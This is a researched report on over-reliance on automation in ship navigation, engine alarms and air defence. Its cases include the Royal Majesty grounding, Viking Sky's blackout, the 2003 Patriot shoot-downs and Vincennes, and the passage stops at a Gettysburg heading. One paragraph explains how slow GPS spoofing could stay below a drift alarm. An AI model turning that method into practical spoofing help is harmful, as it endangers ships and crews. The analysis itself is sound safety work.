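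Some of the crew saw signs of the error. In the early evening, the chief officer found a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck well to the west, but glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. His relief, the second officer, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts then reported a yellow light, several high red lights and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on any of them.

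In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB first lists the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge, but it also blames the system's design, the company's training and the second officer's inaction. The design deserves more of the blame than that order suggests, since no setting of the position alarm would have caught this fault. Even so, the lookouts' independent view could have saved the ship. This applies fairly directly to small warships, where a navy that removes lookouts because electronic navigation is reliable loses the people best placed to notice when it is wrong.

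### False positions from interference

A ship can also lose its position because somebody interferes with the satellite signals. Jamming drowns them in noise, and the receiver will normally show that it has no position. Spoofing replaces them with imitation signals, from which the receiver calculates a false position that appears valid. A successfully spoofed receiver may show nothing unusual, not even the SOL and DR that Royal Majesty's receiver displayed.

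On an integrated bridge, one receiver can supply the chart display, the autopilot and the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity and position to others nearby. If the receiver gives a wrong position, other crews may also see the ship in the wrong place. A warship's combat management system may also need the ship's own position to place its tracks on a map or share them with other ships. The ship's records can also be wrong. Royal Majesty's automatic engine log took its speed from the GPS receiver and kept printing 12.7 knots until after the ship reached Boston.

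Comparing GPS with dead reckoning will catch a sudden jump in position but can miss a slow drift. Royal Majesty's autopilot made this comparison and restarted its dead-reckoning estimate from each GPS position that passed. On a similar system, a spoofer who moved the GPS position by less than 200 metres between comparisons could eventually shift it by miles without setting off the alarm.

Near land, radar is a better check, because its echoes of the coast do not depend on satellites. If the coastline on the radar does not line up with the one on the chart, something is wrong. Far out at sea, there is no coastline to compare. Many warships carry an inertial navigator, which works out position from the ship's own movements, but GPS often corrects the errors it gradually builds up. The navigator remains an independent check only if it rejects false corrections.

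GPS interference became a suspected cause of accidents in 2025. In May, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and Windward, a company that analyses ship-tracking data, linked the grounding to GPS jamming. In June, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz while many ships in the area were broadcasting false positions. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates, citing preliminary information, attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgment by one of the ships.

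Neither statement comes from a full accident investigation. The MSC Antonia case looks stronger, but the false positions in its tracking data show that there was interference, not that the crew steered by those positions. To establish the cause, an investigator would need to know what positions the bridge displays showed, what the radar showed and whether anyone compared them. Both accidents involved merchant ships, so neither shows how a naval crew would have coped.

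### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm can miss a real fault or sound when nothing is wrong. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If a low-oil alarm is set to sound at a higher oil level, it gives earlier warning but also goes off more often when the ship rolls.

Even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds, because real faults are rare. Let *p* be the chance of a fault in a given hour, *h* the chance that the alarm catches it, and *f* the chance of a false alarm in an hour without a fault. Then

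P(fault given alarm) = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the chance of a fault in any hour is *p* = 0.001, the chance that the alarm catches a fault is *h* = 0.95, and the chance of a false alarm in an hour without a fault is *f* = 0.01. In 10,000 hours, a little over a year of continuous running, about 10 faults will occur. The alarm will catch 9 or 10 of them and sound falsely about 100 times, so about 9% of alarms will be real.

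As machinery becomes more reliable, a smaller percentage of alarms are real. If faults become ten times rarer and the alarm stays the same, fewer than 1% of alarms are real. A designer could make the alarm less sensitive to reduce false alarms. If, at the original fault rate, this cut false alarms to one in 1,000 hours but the alarm caught only 70% of faults, about 41% of alarms would be real. The crew would get no warning of the other 30% of faults.

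If an engineer checks the original alarm with a separate, equally accurate sensor and it also indicates a fault, the chance that the fault is real rises from 9% to about 90%. The second measurement adds almost no information if both depend on the same faulty sensor.

An alarm that signals a real fault only 9% of the time can still be worth investigating if the fault could wreck an engine. If each check takes five minutes, an engineer spends about an hour for every real fault she finds. But a ship has many alarms. With 200 like this one, an alarm would sound every 27 minutes on average, and the checks would take up nearly a fifth of one engineer's watch.

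The formula also assumes that the alarm can detect the fault. Royal Majesty's position alarm could detect a jump in the satellite position, but *h* was effectively zero for a receiver that had switched to dead reckoning.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People tend to ignore alarms that are often false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be real. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or to almost none. Matching is a poor strategy, because if 9% of alarms are real and a crew checks a random 9% of all alarms, it will investigate only about one in eleven real faults.

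False alarms may also do more harm than missed faults. In *On the independence of compliance and reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had 32 students track a target while an automated aid checked for faults. An aid that tended to raise false alarms hurt overall performance more than one that tended to miss faults. False alarms made the students less willing to act when the aid sounded and less willing to trust it when it was quiet. Misses seemed to affect only their trust in the aid when it was quiet.

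Results from professionals at work were more encouraging. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and others, 2009) examined 495 alerts that had warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. About 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored the real ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers could see the aircraft on radar and often acted before the alert sounded. An engineer in a control room cannot see the oil in a tank, so she has much less information for deciding whether to believe an alarm.

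People do not always adjust their trust in automation after it fails. In Riley's experiment, which Gawron reviews, students used the automation just as much after it had failed as before. A crew may therefore keep relying on a system that recently failed and still ignore a correct alarm.

### Viking Sky

On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all engine power in a storm off the Norwegian coast and drifted to within a ship's length of running aground, with 1,374 people aboard. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's report, *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024), found that the ship's diesel generators had too little lubricating oil. As the ship rolled and pitched, the pumps sucked in air, oil pressure fell and the protection systems shut the engines down. The report dates the first warnings to more than a day before the power loss.

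The first low-oil alarm on the voyage sounded soon after 01:00 on 22 March. The engineer acknowledged it within two seconds, and it cleared itself about a minute later. Four more sounded on the morning of the accident. Each cleared within a minute and disappeared from the screen, and nobody mentioned them when the watch changed. The engine control room had about 50 alarms between 04:00 and 08:00 and about 150 in the next four hours. Of those 150, 88 were tank warnings that sounded almost simultaneously, probably because of a shared pressure sensor.

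The engineers had good reason to distrust the oil sensors. The sensors were designed to measure up to 15 metres of water but were measuring about half a metre of oil, so their error was large relative to the depth of oil. Crew members and technicians had tried to correct them by changing the setting for the sensor's height above the tank floor. This made the sensor match a manual reading at one oil level, but the two diverged again once the level changed.

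| Generator | Oil at delivery in 2017, m³ | Manual reading on the day, m³ | Sensor reading on the day, m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

The table overstates the loss of oil for generators 2 and 4. They were probably stopped when the shipyard took the readings at delivery, and a stopped engine returns roughly a cubic metre of oil to its tank. Generator 3 was out of service on the day of the accident.

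The sensors read too low, but the tanks did need oil. The crew measured them by hand, which was the right independent check, and logged the results as normal. Nobody had told them the minimum level. They had also lowered the alarm limits over time, probably to reduce alarms. The NSIA noted that topping up the oil after a low-level alarm is a basic task for any engineer, and said the poor instructions and sensors did not fully explain why nobody did it. The tanks were also shallower than recommended, but the NSIA's simulations suggested the blackout would probably not have happened if they had been filled to the engine maker's highest recommended level.

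At 13:37, generator 4 reported low oil pressure, and the control system began moving its electrical load to the other two. The engineer acknowledged the alarms, which cleared within a minute. Eight minutes later, generators 4 and 2 shut down. The messages that gave the cause, low oil pressure, appeared about eight seconds after the shutdown alarms, with some 50 other alarms in between. The engineers restarted generator 2, but at 13:58 it stopped again, along with generator 1, and the ship blacked out.

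About 1,000 alarms followed in ten seconds. They all had the same priority, so an open refrigerator door ranked equally with an engine shutting down for lack of oil pressure. The system did not group related alarms or suggest what to do about them. Before the accident, the screen often showed two or three pages of still-active alarms that engineers had acknowledged.

The engineers took 14 minutes to start pumping oil into the tanks and 39 to get both propulsion motors running. The flood of alarms partly explains the delay, but the machinery diagrams on their screens had shown low oil pressure since the first shutdowns, 13 minutes before the blackout. The NSIA thought that stress and the rush to restart the engines may have kept them from looking for the cause. They had also never practised recovering from a blackout without a spare generator.

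Engineers in other control rooms have had the same trouble. In 2010, the engineer on duty on the liner Queen Mary 2 was accepting about one alarm a minute before an explosion cut the ship's power. Some of those alarms had warned of the developing fault more than half an hour beforehand.

A small warship should produce fewer alarms than a cruise ship, which has extra systems such as swimming pools to monitor. If the supplier groups related alarms, as Chilcott and Kennedy recommend, a burst of 88 tank warnings might appear as a single line. But a small warship may have only one engineer on duty, and if the engine room is unattended, that engineer may be elsewhere when the first alarm sounds. On Viking Sky, the chief engineer took about six minutes to reach the control room after the first generators stopped, which left seven minutes before the blackout.

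## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot missile battery had about one minute to decide whether a symbol on their screen was a missile heading for their radar, far less time than Viking Sky's engineers had. They fired at what turned out to be a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

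Patriot is a land-based system whose software follows rules that engineers wrote. About three people sit at a battery's controls at a time. Like the watch in a small warship's combat information centre, they have to judge a labelled track on a screen in very little time, sometimes with nobody else to ask. A Patriot crew in 2003 could not check a contact with a camera or a second radar, as a ship's crew often can.

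### How a battery detects, classifies and fires

A Patriot battery has one radar, several launchers and a control station in the back of a truck. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and the Air Force has the final say over what they may shoot at. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the parts work together. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

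When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track and classifies the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's own signal) or some other type, mostly from the way it flies. The system can also send an IFF query, and the lack of a reply counts towards a hostile classification. The crew sees the result as a symbol and is supposed to add information the computer doesn't have, such as where friendly aircraft are due and which weapons the enemy owns.

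In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a misclassified aircraft gets shot at if the crew does nothing. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. Its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step.

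In 2003, Patriot units' task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, they were not assigned to shoot at aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 17,900 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

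The descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight at them. The system queried the track and got no IFF reply. The crew fired, and the inquiry found that they had followed the rules for self-defence.

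The battery received no reply from the Tornado for two separate reasons. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado didn't reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before engine start and the navigator had checked his switches at the right times, yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had replied to any query during the mission. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew theirs had failed.

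The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery worked on its own, not that a machine made the decisions. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. It also suspected that poor communications had made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes.

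The accounts leave some doubt about the operating mode. The British Ministry of Defence doesn't name it, but says the crew had about a minute to decide before they launched the missile, which sounds like semi-automatic mode. Hawley traces both shoot-downs to the Army's use of automatic mode. The two accounts could both be right if the battery used automatic mode only for ballistic missiles. The crew's mistake was acting on a false classification if the system was in semi-automatic mode, or failing to veto it if the system was in automatic mode.

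If the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. They could not have known that, and a real missile might have destroyed the radar and killed them while they waited.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy missile site and fired. Ding's *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2024) states that the pilot destroyed the battery, whereas Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* mentions only a radar. Nobody was hurt. Pilots had good reason to be nervous, because Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier Kitty Hawk, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns, according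 to UPI (2003).

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This arrangement was in place when a Patriot shot down and killed White near Karbala, Iraq, on 2 April.

According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, who controlled the batteries' fire, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that uses its own seeker as it nears the target. With no ballistic missile to home in on, the seeker picked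 up White's jet.

Because of the precaution, making a launcher ready also gave the system permission to fire, but the tactical director thought of it only as preparation. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. This was mode confusion, and watching the radar picture more closely would not have prevented it.

The US military's findings differ from Hawley's account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* describes a short summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. The summary concluded that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming missile and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but it gave no details. Hawley says there was a false track and that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The two accounts of the misidentification may be compatible, because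 Ding explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic trajectories, or ghost tracks. White's jet may therefore have helped to create the false track that led to his death. The disagreement over the soldiers' conduct is harder to resolve because the summary doesn't identify the procedures.

An Army board recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch, when the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight, and adds that the launch crew may not have known they had hit an aircraft. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings because the head of Central Command had asked for a review.

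### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Patriots engaged all nine, and the Board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. When real targets are this rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce many false ones, as with alarms for rare engine faults.

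Let *m* be the chance that the software takes a friendly aircraft for a missile at some point in a sortie. The share of apparent missiles that are real is then

9 / (9 + 41,000*m*).

| Sorties misclassified | False targets | Real targets | Share of targets that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in about 4,600 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |

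If software classified 99.9% of sorties correctly, four in five of its missile reports would therefore still be wrong. The top row uses the two aircraft that Patriots shot down. The true misclassification rate was probably higher, since some false targets may not have led to a launch.

The formula treats each sortie as a single chance for error, although about 60 batteries could observe the same aircraft repeatedly. The Board put the possible observations in the millions, so one error per million would be enough to produce a few false targets. The formula also assumes that every sortie carries the same risk, but a jet descending towards a battery without working IFF was in far more danger than one in level flight with working IFF. Finally, it assumes that the radar detects every real missile. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots did not engage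 another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. If the six count as real targets, the 18% in the last row rises to 27%.

The average also hides a difference between types of target. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles. Neither the Board nor the British inquiry mentions an actual anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired none, every anti-radiation missile symbol on a Patriot screen during the war was false.

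Holding fire would not necessarily have saved lives. In 1991, a Scud that a Patriot had failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. With 41 false targets and nine real ones, firing at everything would kill fewer people than firing at nothing if each missile that got through killed more than about nine people, assuming each false target was an aircraft carrying two people and every shot hit. A ballistic missile aimed at a crowded base could kill that many, but most missiles would not. Crews needed a quick way to tell false targets from real ones. A check that removed nine in ten false targets would leave about four of the 41, but it would have to be fast enough for crews to still stop the real missiles.

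### Hawley's diagnosis

In Hawley's view, the Army came to trust Patriot because it appeared to succeed in 1991. Scientists disputed how many Scuds it had hit, and there were anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war convinced that the system worked. It kept using the automatic mode without asking whether logic designed for nuclear war suited crowded airspace. It also shortened training and put less experienced people at the consoles. Hawley warned about all this in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

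The change of mode also left operators to watch the automation and step in when it failed, the job Bainbridge had described in industrial plants. After the shoot-downs, Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that no crew can sustain such vigilance. In the minute of panic, the crew also has to work out what is happening before it can judge whether to intervene.

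Training made this worse. Crews practised set drills until they qualified for duty, and they learned to trust the system. The Army's own board criticised the rote drills. Hawley argues that such training leaves people, like the software, able to handle familiar cases but not odd ones. He says a poorly trained crew that accepts whatever the computer reports turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one. If he is right, the uncertainty over the Tornado battery's mode matters less, because the crew would have fired in either mode.

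Other investigators support much of this. The British inquiry found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The Defense Science Board called the operating procedure "largely automatic" and poorly suited to the conditions of the war.

Hawley is less convincing on what better training would have achieved. He is partly judging his own prediction, and his evidence for its accuracy includes an Army investigator's remark that everything had been predicted in the 1992 paper. He admits that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error will occur much better than when or how often. He also reports no trial in which better-trained crews faced the same two situations.

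### Classification rules, IFF and data links

The British inquiry listed the classification criteria among the causes and thought they should have been much tighter, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria might well have prevented the Tornado's loss even with a trusting crew, since the symbol might never have appeared. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, writes that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or added it to the crews' training.

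According to the British inquiry, a Mode 4 IFF reply would also have prevented both the Tornado's misclassification and the shot. The Defense Science Board put IFF first on its list of shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

IFF explains less about White's death. If Hawley is right that the system fired at a ghost track, a reply from White's jet might have made no difference, because the track was not the jet. The Board's emphasis on IFF fits the F/A-18 shoot-down better if Central Command is right that the batteries misidentified the aircraft itself.

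The Board's other concern was the exchange of data. Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis warships had neither the communication links to share what they saw nor the means to match one system's tracks with another's, though people tended to assume they did. This left some batteries largely on their own. The lack of shared data probably contributed to the Tornado's loss, as the British board concluded. In the F/A-18 case, the battalion was in contact with its batteries and used that contact to give the fatal order. Sending the ghost track to more screens would not have exposed it, but a second sensor that showed no missile might have.

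### The way the Army bought its software

Ding traces the accidents to the way Patriot's software was developed years before the war. The Pentagon and its contractor, Raytheon, used the waterfall method. They wrote the requirements first, then designed and built the system, and tested it with users near the end, when major changes had become too expensive. Congressional auditors reported that in an earlier round of Patriot development, the Army went ahead with production even though tests had revealed major problems.

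Ding's clearest example is the attack on Dhahran. A timing error made the Patriot's computer track missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but nobody hurried to install it because the specialists did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Crews could have corrected that assumption. On the 2003 shoot-downs, Ding argues that developers who had worked with operators from the start might have seen the need for classification rules that a unit could adapt to the local threat.

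Hawley also blames the waterfall method, but Ding takes much of his evidence from Hawley, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They disagree mainly about the crew. Ding thinks that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they had too little time and information to override the classification.

That view is reasonable for the Tornado shoot-down, where the crew's best option was to wait, against doctrine, for a reclassification they had no reason to expect. It fits the F/A-18 less well. Ding concedes that developers would have had trouble foreseeing the ghost tracks, whereas an officer who understood the operating modes well could have prevented the launch by giving a different order. The communications equipment that had not arrived also had little to do with software acquisition.

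### Would an alert crew have done better?

| Finding | Aircraft | What an alert crew could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Tornado | Doubted the symbol, if they knew which missiles Iraq had |
| Silent IFF fault in the aircraft | Tornado | Remembered that no reply does not prove hostility, but not detected the fault |
| Mode 1 codes not loaded | Tornado | Kept asking for the codes before the mission |
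| No direct link to headquarters | Tornado | Called the neighbouring battery, if a minute was long enough |
| Doctrine of firing early | Tornado | Waited, against their training |
| False ballistic missile track | F/A-18 | Suspected interference, if they had learned to recognise it |
| Launchers made ready in automatic mode | F/A-18 | Checked the mode before giving the order |
| Missile not aborted | F/A-18 | Aborted it, if the evidence was as clear as the Army board thought |

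There is little evidence that the crew in the Tornado case was complacent, since the British inquiry identified no worthwhile check that they had skipped. The system queried IFF, the track met all the criteria and the crew followed their rules. They probably relied too heavily on the classification, which is automation bias, but they had almost no other information, and the Army had taught them to rely on it. A more suspicious crew with the same information and the same minute to decide might still have fired.

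In the F/A-18 case, somebody failed to ask which mode the batteries were in, though asking would have taken seconds and a wrong guess could be fatal. But forgetting a mode is different from trusting a system too much, and the tactical director wanted to keep the decision to fire in human hands. The failure to abort is the most likely example of complacency, but without the evidence that the Army board relied on, outsiders can't tell whether he had a fair chance to act.

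The charge of complacency fits the Army better than its crews. Exercises had shown IFF failing, and tests had shown aircraft being classified as missiles. Unlike the crews, the Army had this evidence and years to act on it, but it did not check the system.

### What the Army changed

The first change was the standby order, which contributed to White's death. After that, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to ask permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot fired no more missiles, and fortunately Iraq fired none that it needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

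The longer-term changes were more useful. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers the most important change. It also added oversight of decisions to fire, upgraded the software and adjusted the displays. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question a classification.

Training did not become much longer, though, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making the same sort of mistake, especially when events didn't follow the script. These tests are the best evidence that the reforms were incomplete, but the account comes only from Hawley, who gives no figures.

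The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. This would help if operators had better information and more points at which to intervene. Requiring them to approve more launches based on the same symbol would add delay without improving their decisions much. Hawley accepts that a heavy missile attack requires a highly automatic response, because people who intervene too often could let missiles through. A small warship under attack by several missiles would face the same problem, with fewer people to share the decisions.

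The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail. Both would reveal a fault before the aircraft came within range of a battery, in time to use the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The Defense Science Board also called for safe return corridors, which would protect an aircraft even if its crew never learned of the fault.

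### Kuwait, 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in another friendly-fire incident on 2 March 2026, at the start of the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. The US Central Command press release *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, but does not name the weapon.

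Later press reports point to a fighter rather than a Patriot battery like those involved in 2003, although the phrase suggests a ground battery and Kuwait operates Patriots. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays accounts from unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine and The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. US officials had not confirmed this, and Central Command declined to comment.

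The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), in a version that covers events up to September, still cites Central Command's March statement for the three losses. If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, Patriot's classification rules and operating modes played no part, and investigators would need to establish what he saw, what his controllers told him and whether the F-15Es answered IFF queries.

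## Friendly and civilian aircraft misidentified by warships

A warship's crew can usually get more evidence about an aircraft than a Patriot crew could in 2003. They can compare their radar picture with reports from other ships and aircraft, look up which flights to expect and call the pilot by radio. Warships have still fired at friendly and civilian aircraft. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In December 2024 another US cruiser, Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy jet and narrowly missed a second. The crew of the first jet ejected.

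Both ships belonged to the Ticonderoga class, which sails with more than 300 people, and both used Aegis, a combat management system that follows written rules. They had enough people to watch the screens, so any lesson for a ship with a crew of 23 has to account for the difference in crew size.

### How a track gets its identity

Once the radar is tracking an object, an operator or a software rule labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile, using whatever other evidence is available.

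| Source | What it adds | What the operator sees if it drops out |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's radar | Position, height, speed and course | No track, or one that first appears close to the ship with little history |
| IFF | A coded reply that only a friendly aircraft should be able to send | The same blank that a hostile aircraft would produce |
| Data link | Friendly aircraft's own position reports, and tracks from other ships | A radar track without a friendly label |
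| Flight plans | Which aircraft should be where, and when | Nothing unusual, even if the plan has changed |
| Voice reports | Answers from pilots, controllers and other ships | Silence, or an answer based on somebody else's incomplete picture |

American ships and jets share data over a network called Link 16. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that each aircraft on the network automatically sends messages, known as PPLI, that give its identity and precise location. The ship's software has to match each message to a radar track in the same place. If the message arrives late or the positions don't match, the radar track may stay unlabelled.

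A missing IFF reply is therefore only as informative as the equipment is reliable. Let *q* be the chance that a contact is friendly, judged from everything except IFF, and *r* the chance that a friendly aircraft shows no reply. If hostile aircraft never send a valid reply, then

P(friendly given no reply) = *qr* / (*qr* + 1 − *q*).

Suppose the crew is initially 90% sure that a contact is friendly, and hostile aircraft never reply. If only 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a missing reply lowers the probability that the contact is friendly to 15%. If a fault hides half of all friendly replies, the probability falls only to 82%. The operator sees no reply in either case, and can interpret this correctly only if someone has told them about the fault.

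### Aegis and the Army-Navy contrast

Aegis crews choose how much to automate by switching on sets of rules, which the Navy calls doctrines. If none are on, a person assigns every identity. Kahn and colleagues describe three identification doctrines, which a crew can use separately or together. One sends an IFF query to every aircraft in a chosen area. Another assigns identities from location, speed, course and IFF. The third removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter, which clears the screen but could hide a real contact if the criteria are wrong.

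In the Auto SM weapons setting, the system picks out threatening targets and notifies the crew, who fire by hand. In Auto-Special, the system fires at any target that meets set criteria unless somebody stops it.

The Army's Patriot missile system has settings comparable to those of the Navy's Aegis. Kahn and colleagues argue that, although the machines were similar, the Army tended to rely on the system and the Navy on the human. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty.

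The manual supports this contrast only when crews had time to check. It instructed crews who got no IFF reply to have as many aircraft as possible look at the contact, but if time was short, to "assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew with one minute left would have made the same decision as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, however sceptical their training had made them. Kahn and colleagues also rely on manuals, staffing and a few accidents, which don't show how often Navy crews overruled Aegis.

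### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. Vincennes's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on their radar.

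The official investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but people in the combat information centre reported that it was descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis also identified the aircraft as civilian, whereas *Machine Failing* says only that the system's data were accurate. The more limited claim is safer, because other evidence was misleading. The Fogarty report found that an operator had picked up a military IFF code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, where his query was still pointed. The airliner had also left 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match to the timetable the crew consulted.

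One of the two main explanations for the false reports of a descent is that operators mistook the aircraft's distance, which was falling, for its height. The Aegis display had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a controller had to remember or write down earlier heights and compare them during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

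The other explanation involves the track number, which Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later tried to reconstruct:

1. Vincennes followed the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby American ship, USS Sides, had entered it as 4131.
2. Aegis recognised that these were the same aircraft and kept the number 4131.
3. The number 4474 then passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman.
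4. When somebody on Vincennes asked for an update on 4474, the height that came up belonged to the aircraft that was landing.

*Machine Failing* treats this sequence as possible but unproven. Aegis did not alert the operator when it changed a number, which was a serious design fault whether or not it misled anyone that day.

Kahn and colleagues present Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, in which people trained to be sceptical failed to trust a system that was right. Neither explanation fits that description well, because an operator who confused distance with height would have misread the system, and one who looked up track number 4474 and believed the answer would have trusted it. Vincennes does support the broader point that putting people in charge of identification doesn't prevent mistakes.

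The Navy and Congress emphasised "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread or ignore evidence against it. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Both explanations can be true, because expectation influences people most when a display is ambiguous. But they call for different remedies, since training might weaken an expectation but only the manufacturer could add the missing height indicator.

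A larger team doesn't help much if its members don't watch their displays. According to Newsweek, the officer who was supposed to use Aegis data to direct Vincennes's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. Earlier Aegis trials had not exposed such problems. Congressional auditors found that crews in those trials could often work out roughly when a test target would appear and from which direction. The crew of Vincennes had no such warning before the airliner appeared during a gunfight.

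### The faults aboard Gettysburg

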